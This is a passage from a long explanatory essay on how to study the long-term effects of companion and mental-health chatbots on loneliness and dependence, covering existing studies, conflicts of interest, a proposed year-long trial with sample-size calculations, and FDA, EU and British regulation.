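Subtracting each group's earlier level removes lasting differences between the groups, and subtracting the comparison group's change removes trends that affect everyone, such as a gloomier mood across Reddit. On this measure, the share of posts that an automatic classifier labeled as lonely rose by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points more among Replika users, depending on the comparison group. The share labeled as suicidal rose by 0.61 to 1.39 points more. Not all the changes were alarming, since Replika users also wrote more about other people.

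The calculation can't correct for a misfortune that affects only one group around the time its members start using Replika. In one post that Yuan and colleagues paraphrase, the writer had been losing friends, found the loneliness hard to bear, and wondered whether Replika could help. That loneliness began before the writer tried the app and might have grown with or without it. The start date is also imprecise, because someone may use Replika for months before posting about it. And people write differently in a forum about companionship than in one about films, so unless the researchers excluded posts in the Replika forums, some of the change may reflect where people were writing.

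Yuan and colleagues argue that randomly assigning companion chatbots would be neither practical nor ethical. Guingrich and Graziano's trial shows that it can be practical, at least for a few weeks. The objection is stronger for trials lasting a year or more.

Company records show behavior directly. Phang and colleagues tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months, using automatic classifiers to look for emotional cues, such as seeking support or expressing affection. Most users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and for a few people, more than half of their conversations contained a given cue. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the daily figures of each person who had used ChatGPT on at least 14 days. Most people's lines were flat or falling, but a small group's rose.

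The falling lines are less reassuring than they look because people entered the study on a day when they ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode. Someone selected on an unusually intense day will probably be less intense later, even if their habits haven't changed. Some lines will also rise by chance when researchers fit thousands of them to erratic daily figures, which makes the increases less worrying. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in people's lives caused the real increases. They surveyed users only once, so the records can't show whether people whose conversations became more emotional ended up better or worse off.

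### Comparing the designs

| Study | What it can identify | Period | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika or word games (Guingrich and Graziano) | The effect of starting, for volunteers | 3 weeks | Volunteers may not resemble people who seek out a companion |
| *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* | The effect of a break, for users willing to take one | 2 weeks, then 2 weeks of follow-up | Expectations, self-report and uneven dropout |
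| One Character.AI survey (Zhang and colleagues) | Which users report lower well-being | A single moment | Reverse causation |
| Two Character.AI surveys (*Living with AI Companions*) | Whether earlier use predicts later well-being | About 12 months | Later use, contact and well-being measured together |
| Four surveys (Folk and Dunn) | Whether chatbot use or loneliness tends to come first | 12 months, in four-month steps | Noisy measurement and unrecorded changes in people's lives |
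| Reddit posts (Yuan and colleagues) | Changes in language compared with similar posters | A year before and a year after | Misfortunes that prompt people to try Replika |
| ChatGPT records (Phang and colleagues) | Changes in heavy users' emotional conversations | Up to 3 months | No comparison group, and selection on unusually heavy days |

The studies agree most on reverse causation, in which loneliness leads to chatbot use. Folk and Dunn found, on every measure they used, that people lacking social connection later used chatbots more. Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots. Some of the loneliness among users of companion chatbots therefore almost certainly existed before they started, so simply comparing them with other people will exaggerate the harm.

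Two findings also suggest that AI use displaces time with other people. In the deactivation experiment, people saw others more often when they gave up AI, and Character.AI users who chatted more intensively spent less time with people in person. The deactivation experiment is stronger evidence because only it assigned the difference in AI use at random.

The studies disagree about well-being. Giving up AI for two weeks did not significantly change it, while sustained use of Character.AI was associated with slightly lower well-being. The studies covered different products and periods, and the Character.AI result may partly reflect unhappy people chatting more. The studies also disagree about whether the amount of use matters. The effect of giving up AI did not depend on how much time people spent with it each day, but more intensive use of Character.AI predicted lower well-being through continued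 use.

The Replika trial found no significant effect on loneliness, but it was far too small to reliably detect an effect of 0.10 SD, so this result doesn't contradict the deactivation experiment.

The best evidence for displacement therefore comes from people who use ChatGPT mainly to get things done, but critics worry more about people who use chatbots for company. A deactivation experiment with Replika or Character.AI users would test that concern much more directly, but it would be harder to run. The users with the fewest friends might refuse to take part, and losing access to their chatbot for two weeks could hurt them.

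## Checking who paid for the study and who holds the data

The company behind a companion chatbot could make such an experiment much easier, because it knows which accounts are years old and could check whether people who agreed to stop using the chatbot did. But it would also have a conflict of interest, since it would be funding a test of whether its customers are better off without its product. That doesn't make its research wrong, but it is a good reason to ask who controlled each part of a study.

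### Six questions

Readers who check only who paid for a study of a health app will miss most of the ties between researchers and the apps they study. In 2016, *Patient-Facing Mobile Apps to Treat High-Need, High-Cost Populations* reviewed 175 studies. For-profit companies had funded only 12 of them (7%), but in 107 (61%) the researchers or their employer had helped build the app. Almost half of the studies had no funding statement.

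*Efficacy and Conflicts of Interest in Randomized Controlled Trials* found a similar gap in 14 trials of the meditation app Headspace. The company had not funded 13 of them, and its role in the other was unclear. Yet seven had declared conflicts of interest involving Headspace or its rival Calm. The most common tie was minor, free premium access for participants, but in two trials company staff had helped plan or carry out the study.

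| Question | Where to look | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | Funding statement | Funders choose which questions get money |
| Who built the product? | Methods and authors' affiliations | People tend to believe in what they have built |
| Who works for the maker or owns shares in it? | Competing-interests statement, and news since publication | A good result could make them richer |
| Who held the raw data? | Methods and data statement | Other researchers can check only what the holder releases |
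| Who could stop publication? | The research contract, or the authors themselves | Unfavorable trials may never appear |
| Did the team register its outcomes in advance and report them all? | The trial registry, compared with the paper | A team can otherwise pick the outcomes that look best |

A study's funding, authorship and shareholdings show who would gain from a good result. To judge whether those people could have influenced the result, readers also need to know who controlled the data and publication.

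### Four studies with different interests behind them

Dartmouth College paid for the Therabot trial, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. The funding source doesn't reveal the researchers' ties to a company. The people who ran the trial had been developing Therabot since 2019, and Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that Jacobson and Heinz have co-founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring it into use. Any profit is uncertain, since Heinz told Valley News that he couldn't say when, or whether, Therabot would reach the market. A disclosure describes researchers' interests when they wrote the paper, so it is worth checking what they have done since.

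Eleven people wrote the paper on the four-week ChatGPT experiment, four from OpenAI and seven from MIT. Fang and colleagues list these affiliations on the first page, but their acknowledgments name no funder. They registered their hypotheses in advance. OpenAI's staff removed personal details from the conversations before passing them to MIT, which protected participants but left MIT dependent on OpenAI for a complete record. Nothing suggests that OpenAI withheld anything. The paper doesn't state whether the company could have delayed or stopped publication.

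OpenAI did help publish an unwelcome finding, that heavy use was linked to loneliness. But the experiment had no group without ChatGPT, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge, so it could not have produced the most damaging result, that using ChatGPT left people worse off than not using it.

Knowing who paid for a study doesn't replace checking its methods. Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study, and excluded anyone who skipped the daily task three days in a row. Readers would learn little from the results about people who lost interest, regardless of who funded the study.

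Five of the British trial's seven authors, who compared warmer and colder chatbots, worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Governments don't usually profit from a particular chatbot, but one might want AI to look dangerous enough to justify a policy, or safe enough to attract investment. One author also had a post at Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with work by human experts. The paper by Kirk and colleagues has no statement on funding or competing interests, so readers can't tell from it whether these ties affected the study.

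In other respects the trial was unusually open. The team used a model that anyone can download, so its maker could not change the chatbot halfway through or decide which data to release. The researchers registered their plans, listed their departures from them, and published their data and code. They left the registered outcomes on persuasion, including a weekly task about participants' willingness to stay in the study, to a separate paper.

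Slingshot, which makes Ash, has a direct stake in the results of studies of its product. In slides on the US Food and Drug Administration's website, the company's presenter disclosed that they received a salary from Slingshot and held shares in it, and that the company had supported the research. The same slides present findings from a study of Ash with New York University. A university partner can improve a study, but the evaluation is not independent if the company pays for the research and supplies the product. The study also had no control group.

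Slingshot's researchers have also published less flattering results, including the survey of former British users' distress at losing Ash. That finding could still help the company if readers take the distress as a sign of how much people valued the app.

### Do developers get better results?

No study in this literature has estimated how much developer involvement changes the results of chatbot trials. The closest evidence is *Clinical Trials for Digital Health Interventions*, which covers 229 randomized trials of apps, websites and other digital tools for mental health, sleep, nutrition and maternal health. Developers were directly involved in 73% of them. After weighting by sample size, the odds of a statistically significant result were 1.23 times as high in those trials as in independent ones (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.31). If half of the independent trials had a significant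 result, about 55% of the trials with developer involvement would.

That gap is small, and the interval looks too narrow. An ordinary comparison of about 167 trials with 62 would give an interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.2, which is consistent with no difference. The weighting probably counted participants almost as if each were a separate trial, which would greatly overstate the certainty. The review also counts significant results and does not estimate whether developers find larger effects.

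The odds of preregistration were about 2.5 times as high in trials involving developers as in independent ones. Developers may have more money for careful trials, or may expect more suspicion. Either way, independence is a poor way to judge whether a trial followed good practice.

*Effects of emotionally oriented parental interventions* cites several psychotherapy studies in which treatments looked considerably better when their developer was on the research team. Psychologists call this researcher allegiance, and it doesn't require a financial motive. Part of the difference may be real, because a therapy's inventor may deliver it better or train others well. That explanation is weaker for a chatbot, since everyone can receive the same software, but a developer's staff can still send more reminders or fix participants' technical problems faster than an ordinary company would.

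Some indirect evidence suggests that commercial bias is not large. *Public availability of evidence-based mental health apps* found an average benefit of 0.33 SD for self-guided apps that the public can get and 0.45 SD for those it can't. If commercial interests greatly inflated results, we might expect the available apps to show a larger benefit than the unavailable ones. But this is a rough test, because universities also release apps and companies withdraw products that fail.

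Unpublished trials are a separate problem. *Patient Engagement with Conversational Agents in Health Applications 2016–2022* found only 14 randomized trials of health chatbots, along with signs that trials with poor results were missing. Results from small trials vary a lot by chance, so some should be poor even if a chatbot works. When nearly all the published results are good, researchers or companies may have left the poor ones unpublished. With only 14 trials of chatbots for different conditions, the pattern could also have other causes.

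### How a true result can mislead

A company can get a reassuring result without falsifying anything. Suppose a chatbot reduces depression by 0.5 SD compared with a waitlist but by only 0.1 SD compared with journaling, and some users become dependent on it from the third month. If the company runs a four-week trial against a waitlist and measures only depression, it will report a benefit of 0.5 SD and no safety concerns. An independent statistician with the raw data would get the same numbers. Another team could test the chatbot against journaling for a year, ask about dependence, and find that the benefit was only 0.1 SD and that some users had become dependent.

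Each of the company's choices has an ordinary business reason. A short trial costs less and finishes before the next version comes out. Using a waitlist as the comparison group is cheap and tends to make a product look good. Lower depression scores help with advertising, while asking about dependence can bring bad publicity and rarely gives the company anything to advertise. Preregistration doesn't prevent these choices, because a company can register a four-week depression score, report it faithfully, and never ask about anything else.

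A company may also count heavy use as success. *Patient-Facing Mobile Apps to Treat High-Need, High-Cost Populations* includes 61 health app studies that looked at usage, and reports that usage was sufficient in 53 and lower than expected in the other eight. The review has no category for too much use. That makes sense for an app that reminds people to take their medicine, but someone who spends two hours a night with a companion chatbot could be a satisfied customer or a person in trouble.

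A design that favors the product doesn't prove a commercial motive. The Therabot team had university funding and also chose a waitlist control, an eight-week study period and outcomes that couldn't detect dependence. Readers should judge company and university designs by the same standards, but a company's commercial interest is a reason to look harder for what its trial left out.

### What only companies can see

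Excluding companies from research would shut out the people who know how their chatbot works, which version each participant had and what its safety systems can detect. Without them, many products would probably never have a trial. Jacobson, whose team did test its chatbot, complains in the Dartmouth article that it is easy to release an impressive prototype whose safety nobody has established.

Companies can also observe far more people for far longer than a university recruiting its own participants could afford to. Phang and colleagues ran roughly 36 million automated classifications on more than three million ChatGPT conversations. They also linked 4,076 survey responses to users' accounts, which let them compare what people said about ChatGPT with how they used it. If dependence takes two years to develop in one user in a hundred, company records may be the only place to see it early.

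Companies usually analyze their own records and publish the totals. In the ChatGPT study, software labeled the conversations and kept only the labels, so no employee had to read them. But this also means outsiders have no conversations to check the labels against. OpenAI published the instructions for its classifiers, so other researchers can test them on different conversations, but they can't repeat the original analysis. For example, the joint summary from OpenAI and MIT describes "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions", while the paper itself counts about three million conversations. The larger figure probably refers to the classifications, but outsiders can't inspect the records to confirm this.

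A company can instead share conversations with a university, as OpenAI did with MIT after participants consented, so that a second team can examine the text. But removing names doesn't make a conversation anonymous, since a man who mentions his rare illness, his job and his village may still be easy to identify. The company still prepares the data, and people who agree to share their conversations may have less to hide than those who refuse.

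Researchers can avoid relying on the company by asking users to donate their own data, as about half of the participants did in the two-week experiment on giving up AI. Donation works best for counts and times of use, because full conversations often contain secrets about partners, friends or colleagues who never agreed to take part.

The law can sometimes require companies to share data with researchers. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study certain risks, including risks to mental well-being. It covers only services that the European Commission has designated, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so smaller companion apps fall outside it. Companies can also ask for changes to requests that would expose trade secrets.

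Outside researchers could also write analysis code for an independent organization to run on the company's records inside a secure system, releasing only totals. The organization would need to confirm that the records were complete and withhold results about very small groups, since a table showing one suicidal user in a small town could identify that person. With users' consent, it could read a random sample of conversations to check how often the automatic labels were wrong.

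A separate team can evaluate a trial. Researchers at Ulm University helped develop PSYCHOnlineTHERAPY, which combines online exercises with ordinary psychotherapy. The trial plan, *Clinical and Cost-Effectiveness of PSYCHOnlineTHERAPY*, therefore assigns the evaluation to the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. This makes it harder for developers to choose a favorable analysis, but an evaluator who joins after the trial has been designed can't analyze outcomes that weren't measured.

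The company and the researchers should agree on publication rights before recruitment begins. Their contract could give the company 30 days to read a paper and point out errors or private information, but no power to change its conclusions or block publication. The researchers could publish that clause with the trial plan so that readers know how much control the company had.

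## Putting a long study together

Suppose a company has agreed to such a contract, and a university team wants to find out how using its chatbot for a year affects people. The chatbot is warm, remembers earlier conversations, and is sold as something to talk to in the evenings. Earlier studies have tried most parts of the design the team needs, but not together. The part they have tried least is taking the product away, which medicine has longer experience with.

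### What short drug trials missed

Benzodiazepines, a group of anxiety drugs, came onto the market in 1960 with Librium, followed by Valium in 1963. They work quickly, so trials of a few weeks were enough to show that they relieve anxiety. In 1961 Leo Hollister and colleagues reported that people who suddenly stopped very high doses of Librium could have withdrawal symptoms, including seizures. But many doctors still believed that ordinary doses carried little risk, and controlled studies didn't test this in long-term patients until about twenty years later. The psychiatrists Hannes Petursson and Malcolm Lader gradually replaced the drug with a placebo in 16 people who had taken normal doses for years, and all 16 had withdrawal symptoms. In 1988 Britain's drug safety committee advised doctors to prescribe benzodiazepines for no more than two to four weeks.

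Opioids for chronic pain followed a similar course. Companies tested long-acting opioids mostly in trials of about twelve weeks, but many patients took them for years. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered the makers to study addiction, overdose and other long-term harms of these drugs, which it had already approved. The FDA did not strengthen the warnings based on those studies until 2025. Longer trials had always been possible, as the SPACE trial showed. It randomly assigned 240 American patients with chronic back pain or arthritis to opioids or other painkillers for twelve months, and the opioids improved daily functioning no more than the other drugs did.

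Drug developers now often follow people after the last dose, and the timing of any symptoms helps identify their cause. In a relapse, the original illness comes back and stays. In rebound, the original symptoms return briefly and are worse than before treatment. In withdrawal, new symptoms appear soon after stopping and then fade. If a depressed man feels low when he loses access to his chatbot, his mood alone won't show whether he was dependent on it or is missing a treatment that worked.

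Even the standards for drugs require only modest long-term data. A 1994 international guideline on drugs for long-term use in conditions that aren't life-threatening calls for safety data on about 1,500 people, at least 100 of whom have taken the drug for a year. By the rule of three, finding no cases of a particular harm in 100 people is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

Chatbots differ from benzodiazepines and opioids in several ways. These drugs change how the nervous system responds, so stopping can cause physical illness, and nobody has shown that for a chatbot. Researchers can replace a pill with an identical placebo, but participants notice when a chatbot is taken away. A doctor limits the dose of a drug, while chatbot users set their own and can find a free substitute within a minute. Diazepam is also the same molecule it was in 1963, whereas chatbots change over time. Drug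 withdrawal is a good reason to measure what happens when people stop using a chatbot, but it is weak evidence that they will suffer.

### The protocol

The team should recruit adults who already intend to try a chatbot for companionship or support but don't use one regularly. Such people resemble the company's customers more than the general public does, and the team can still measure them before they start regular use. They should be plentiful, since Kirk and colleagues found before their trial that 33% of their British participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

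A journaling app is a reasonable choice for the control group. According to the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), a good control matches the product in everything, including how long and how often people use it, except its therapeutic element. Matching usage makes sense when testing whether a therapy's content relieves symptoms, but it would be a mistake here because one suspected harm is the loss of time with other people. If both groups had to spend an hour a night on their phones, both would lose that hour, and the trial would find no difference. The team should match the apps' reminders and quality, but let people choose how long to use them.

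A third group, given a version of the chatbot that acts less like a companion, would isolate the effect of that manner. A fourth group, given no product, would provide a comparison closer to the choice most people face. Each group would add over 2,000 people, so the team would need enough money to include both.

After a first week of short daily sessions, participants should use the chatbot as much or as little as they like. Requiring ten minutes a day all year would guarantee exposure, but it would hide which participants would have lost interest. The app should send only its normal notifications.

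The study should measure all seven outcomes at months 1, 3, 6 and 12. The first measurement allows a comparison with existing trials, and the second should show whether novelty has worn off. Loneliness at month 12 is the best main harm outcome because both groups can answer the same questions about it. The next best is loss of control over the use of any chatbot. Full monthly surveys would show more precisely when a change happened, but they would tire people out, so a single monthly question about failed attempts to cut down is a fair compromise.

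Next comes the pause. After the month-12 survey, the team randomly assigns half of the people who still use the chatbot to lose access for two weeks, while the others keep it. It does the same with the people who still use the journal, because anyone may miss a daily routine. The effect of losing the chatbot in particular is:

(paused chatbot users − continuing chatbot users) − (paused journal users − continuing journal users)

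A pause at month six would include people who quit later, but it could also change participants' habits and spoil the twelve-month comparison. Participants in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* reported such changes in their habits.

Participants should agree to a possible pause when they enroll, but learn the date only a day or two beforehand, so that dread doesn't affect their month-12 answers. The company can close the accounts, and participants can report whether they switched to another chatbot. Anyone who feels unsafe can end the pause early. The team should keep surveying participants for at least a month after access returns. In the deactivation experiment, neither feelings of competence nor feelings of control over one's choices differed significantly between groups when the break ended, but two weeks later the group that had gone without AI scored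 0.18 SD higher on each.

The last step is to trace everyone at month 18, including people who left the study. The researchers don't promise the control group the chatbot at the end, so they can still compare the two groups, unlike in a waitlist trial, where the control group eventually gets the chatbot too.

| Time | Chatbot group | Journal group |
|---|---|---|
| Start | All seven outcomes, as far as they apply; random assignment | The same |
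| Months 1, 3 and 6 | All seven outcomes | The same |
| Month 12 | All seven outcomes, then a two-week pause for a random half of remaining users | The same, with a pause from the journal |
| Month 13 | Short survey after access returns | The same |
| Month 18 | Short survey, phone calls to a random sample of leavers, and health records where people agreed | The same |

The two-day pause in the earlier set of outcomes could stay at months 3 and 6. It is probably too short to affect anyone's outcomes over the year, though the team can give it to a random half of participants to check.

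### How many people the trial needs

For two equal groups and an outcome such as a loneliness score, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

*d* is the smallest effect worth detecting, in SD. A difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all trials would miss that threshold by chance. Adding 0.84 puts the true difference far enough above the threshold for 80% of trials to reach significance. The 2 is there because both groups' averages are uncertain.

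The deactivation experiment found a difference in loneliness of 0.10 SD, which is a sensible effect size for a long study to target. Detecting it would take 2 × 7.85 ÷ 0.10², or about 1,570 people per group. Because the formula squares the effect size, *d*, detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many people.

Jabir and colleagues found that trials longer than eight weeks lost 26.6% of the chatbot group on average. At that rate, the team needs to recruit about 2,140 people per group (1,570 ÷ 0.734) to have 1,570 left at the end. A year-long trial could well lose more, and with 40% dropout it would need about 2,620 per group. Recruiting extra people makes up for the lost precision, but it doesn't correct the bias if harmed users are the ones who leave.

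If starting and final loneliness scores correlate at 0.7, adjusting for each person's starting score cuts the required number by about half (1 − 0.7² = 0.51), to roughly 800 people per group before dropout. Recruiting only that many would be unwise, because the correlation over a year may be lower and the trial is also meant to test other effects. With 1,570 people left in each group, it could detect a rise in loss of control from 5% to about 7.4%. The pause has much less power, so it could reveal strong withdrawal effects but would easily miss mild ones. If a fifth of the original 2,140 chatbot users were still active, each half would contain 214 people, enough to detect an effect of about 0.27 SD from losing the chatbot. Subtracting the effect of losing the journal adds noise and raises that to about 0.38 SD, even if as many people are still journaling.

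A sample of about 4,280 people is large but not unreasonable. Kirk and colleagues enrolled 3,534 in their two trials, and 89% of participants scheduled for 21 sessions over four weeks finished. Keeping participants for twelve months would be much harder than recruiting them.

### Other ways to keep a comparison going

An encouragement design avoids telling anyone what to do for a year. Researchers might randomly offer half of a large group a free subscription to a chatbot, or offer half of a chatbot's existing users a tool that limits their time. Most people won't change their use because of the offer. If only 30% do, an effect of 0.10 SD on those people becomes an average difference of 0.03 SD between the groups. The formula then gives about 17,400 people per group, or about 23,800 with 26.6% dropout.

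The researchers can recover the effect on the people who responded by dividing:

effect of use = difference in outcome ÷ difference in the share using the chatbot = 0.03 ÷ 0.30 = 0.10 SD

This works only if the offer affects loneliness solely through chatbot use. A message telling people to stop using the chatbot and call a friend would break that rule, because the call might itself reduce loneliness. The offer also must not lead some people to do the opposite of what it encourages. A company with millions of users could make the offer to 47,600 people in an afternoon, but a university would struggle to recruit that many.

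With staggered access, everyone eventually gets the chatbot, but random groups start at different times. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that the clinical researcher Patricia Arean described one version, called a stepped-wedge design, at the committee's November 2025 meeting. Suppose four groups start at months 0, 4, 8 and 12. Just before the last group starts, researchers can compare people who have had the chatbot for twelve, eight, four and zero months. A harm that starts in the third month of use would appear in each group about three months after that group started. But only a quarter of the participants would have a full year of use by month 12, and the last group would have to wait a year for access.

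This design suits a health service that can't introduce a chatbot everywhere at once. Randomizing clinics instead of individuals requires more participants, because patients at the same clinic tend to resemble each other. With 50 patients per clinic and a correlation of only 0.02 between them, the required number roughly doubles (1 + 49 × 0.02 ≈ 2).

In a holdout design, a company keeps a small random group of users on an older or less companion-like version while everyone else gets the new one. For a service with five million users, a 1% holdout would contain 50,000 people, and keeping them on that version for a year would cost the company little. The comparison would show what the new version changed, but not whether either version was better than no chatbot.

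The company could collect usage records automatically, but it would still have to ask people how they were doing. If only 5.3% replied, as in the survey of former Ash users, it would have to invite about 29,600 people from each group to get 1,570 answers, and those who replied might differ from those who didn't. The holdout group should also receive every safety fix, because it would be indefensible to leave people on a version with a known fault in its responses to suicidal users just to preserve a comparison.

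### Can an early marker replace a year of waiting?

An early marker is something researchers can measure in the first weeks that might stand in for a later harm. Obvious candidates are separation distress, reliance, and the share of people who would rather confide in AI than in a person. Self-disclosure might be another. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people assigned to emotional conversations felt more comfortable sharing personal information than people assigned to political ones, and the gap grew from 4 points to 9 over the month. If any of these markers reliably predicted harm at month 12, later trials could be much shorter.

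Even when a measure predicts an outcome, improving the measure may not improve the outcome. After a heart attack, people with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors used to prescribe encainide and flecainide, which suppress them. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, these drugs made death more likely. Over an average of ten months, 7.7% of the patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.0% on a placebo.

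A company could make the same mistake, or exploit it. Suppose separation distress at month 1 predicts dependence at month 12. The company might reduce the distress by having its chatbot end each conversation with a promise to talk tomorrow. People would feel less distressed when a conversation ended but might use the chatbot even more.

Researchers therefore need to check whether a chatbot's *effect* on the marker predicts its effect on the later harm. They could randomly assign people to several versions of the chatbot and follow them for a year. If the versions that raise separation distress most at month 1 also raise loss of control most at month 12, the marker is promising. Testing the five levels of warmth from Kirk's trial for a year would provide several such comparisons. Other teams would then have to find the same pattern with different products, since a marker that works for a companion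 app may fail for a general-purpose assistant.

In the deactivation experiment, people's greater satisfaction with their social contact a week into the break accounted statistically for part (−0.05 SD) of the fall in loneliness at the end. The analysis was exploratory and satisfaction wasn't randomly assigned, so a third factor may have improved both. The result is a good reason to measure satisfaction in a longer trial, though it doesn't validate it as a marker.

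A marker can still be useful for deciding whom to watch. In Kirk's trial, 23% of people liked the chatbot less over time while becoming sadder to leave it. Suppose that 5% of users are dependent after a year, and that this early pattern appears in 60% of them. Among 1,000 users, it would flag 230, of whom 30 (13%) would become dependent, compared with 20 (2.6%) of the other 770. That difference would help a researcher choose whom to phone, but 200 of the 230 people flagged would not become dependent.

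### Objections from people who would have to run it

The chatbot will change before the trial ends. Across the 100 models that Kirk and colleagues scored for warmth, scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Freezing the model keeps the results clear but may make them out of date, while accepting every update keeps the chatbot current but makes it unclear what the trial tested. A better option is to freeze the model and its personality, allow safety fixes, and record each one. If the company releases a major new version halfway through, the team can give it to a random half of the chatbot group and compare the two versions.

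Members of the control group will use ChatGPT. Forbidding this for a year would be unrealistic, and a control group of people willing to avoid all chatbots would be unusual. The team should ask about other chatbots at every survey and compare the groups as originally assigned. If 70% of the chatbot group and 20% of the control group regularly talk to some companion-like chatbot, the difference in use between the groups is half what it would be if everyone followed their assignment. An effect of 0.10 SD then shrinks to 0.05 SD, which takes about 6,280 people per group to detect. The figure of 2,140 therefore assumes that the difference is still 0.10 SD even though some people don't follow their assignment.

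A year-long trial raises an ethical problem because it exposes people to something that might harm them. Restricting it to people who already plan to use a chatbot eases the problem, since they would be exposed anyway and with less supervision. The trial also needs an independent committee that can see the results by group while the researchers can't. If the committee checks the accumulating data at four evenly spaced points, a 5% threshold at each check would give about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm, so it needs stricter limits, agreed in advance. For example, it might recommend stopping if psychiatric emergencies are more common in the chatbot group with p below 0.01. A small rise in loneliness shouldn't stop the trial, because the trial is being run to measure effects like that.

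Individual participants need protection sooner than a committee can provide it. Staff in the Therabot trial read every reply, but 2,140 people writing at the rate of Therabot's users would send about 3.6 million messages in a year, too many for staff to read. Software would have to flag possible crises for staff to review, and people would have to test how many it missed. If someone becomes suicidal or loses touch with reality, staff should get them help and end their access to the chatbot if it seems to be making things worse. With permission, staff should keep collecting that person's answers.

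Studies of minors need a different design. The FDA's advisers wanted a much higher standard of evidence for people aged 21 and under, including large controlled trials with child mental health specialists and strict limits on use. Giving a fifteen-year-old a new AI companion for a year would be hard to justify before adult results are available. Researchers could start with teenagers who already use one and randomly offer half of them help cutting down. If 60% accepted the help and changed their use, the trial would need about 4,360 teenagers per group before dropout. Parents would normally have to consent, and teenagers should know in advance what staff would tell their parents, because they may otherwise hide the most important answers.

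The most serious objection to a long trial is that it delays help for people with depression, who need it now. But the team can publish the effect on symptoms at month 3 and keep measuring harm, and a regulator could allow limited use in the meantime on condition that the company finishes the trial. The risk, as with the opioid studies, is that a company has little reason to finish the trial quickly once its product is on sale.

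### What regulators ask for

The FDA put some of these questions to its Digital Health Advisory Committee on November 6, 2025. The committee mainly considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who weren't in therapy. It wanted comparison groups better than a waitlist, few exclusions, and outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, including daily functioning and how often the product misses a safety problem. It named overuse and dependence as possible risks and wanted companies to track overuse after release. It asked for long-term safety data on a version sold without a prescription. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that independent investigators should run such trials over "a substantial duration of time".

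Neither summary states how many months that is, and the committee's advice isn't binding. The FDA's briefing paper for the meeting ties trial length to the course of the illness and the expected length of treatment, among other things. That is reasonable for judging a benefit, but a company could propose an eight-week trial for an eight-week treatment even if many patients would keep talking to the chatbot for a year.

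Nine months later the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that states it is neither draft nor final guidance. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that patients, clinicians and companies sent hundreds of comments. The law firm Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years (*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

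According to the consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, the FDA's paper proposes testing a device's competence somewhat as hospitals check a clinician's. Laboratory benchmarks would come first, then clinical confirmation by one of five methods: reviewing existing records, running the device in the background without acting on its output, testing it on standardized patients, having clinicians judge its answers, or following real patients in a prospective study. Not every device would need a prospective study. This matters a great deal for detecting dependence, because the other four methods mainly assess what the chatbot writes, and a user can stop seeing friends while getting excellent replies every night for a year.

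The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. A pilot called TEMPO already works a little like this. The FDA may choose not to enforce some requirements, including authorization before sale, while companies collect data from real use. The pilot covers depression, among other conditions. If that monitoring has no control group, staggered access or a holdout would add one at fairly low cost, and the FDA could require either for early release.

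EU and British rules have a similar gap. Neither set a minimum trial length for mental health chatbots or specifically requires a test for dependence. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence in proportion to a device's risk, and follow-up after it goes on sale. Britain also requires makers to monitor their devices after sale.

### Products that escape the rules

These requirements apply only to medical devices, and whether software counts as one depends largely on what its maker says it is for. According to the law firm Foley's *Digital Health Policy*, the FDA's wellness policy exempts low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle, provided their makers don't claim that they diagnose or treat a disease. A company that describes its chatbot as help with stress, rather than treatment for anxiety, may therefore never need a trial. The Congressional Research Service's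 *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* notes that it is still unclear where generative AI products for mental health fall, and Covington points out that the discussion paper doesn't settle this.

Speakers at the November meeting disagreed about whether this is a problem. Thomas Hull of Slingshot argued that wellness products like Ash can stay low-risk under existing policy, and he warned against overly prescriptive new rules. Diana Zuckerman, a health researcher, replied in effect that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from mild trouble to a crisis. Her point is stronger for long-term harm, because the way someone uses a chatbot can change over months from what the company intended when it labeled the product. Sneha Dave, who runs an organization for young adults with chronic illness, urged the FDA to regulate companion chatbots as medical devices and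 collect long-term data on them.

For now, the rules cover almost none of the AI tools people use. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the American market used generative AI in a regulated way in September 2026. The committee's chair had said at the start of the November meeting that it wouldn't focus on broadly available AI tools. Those include ChatGPT, the chatbot most people turn to for support.
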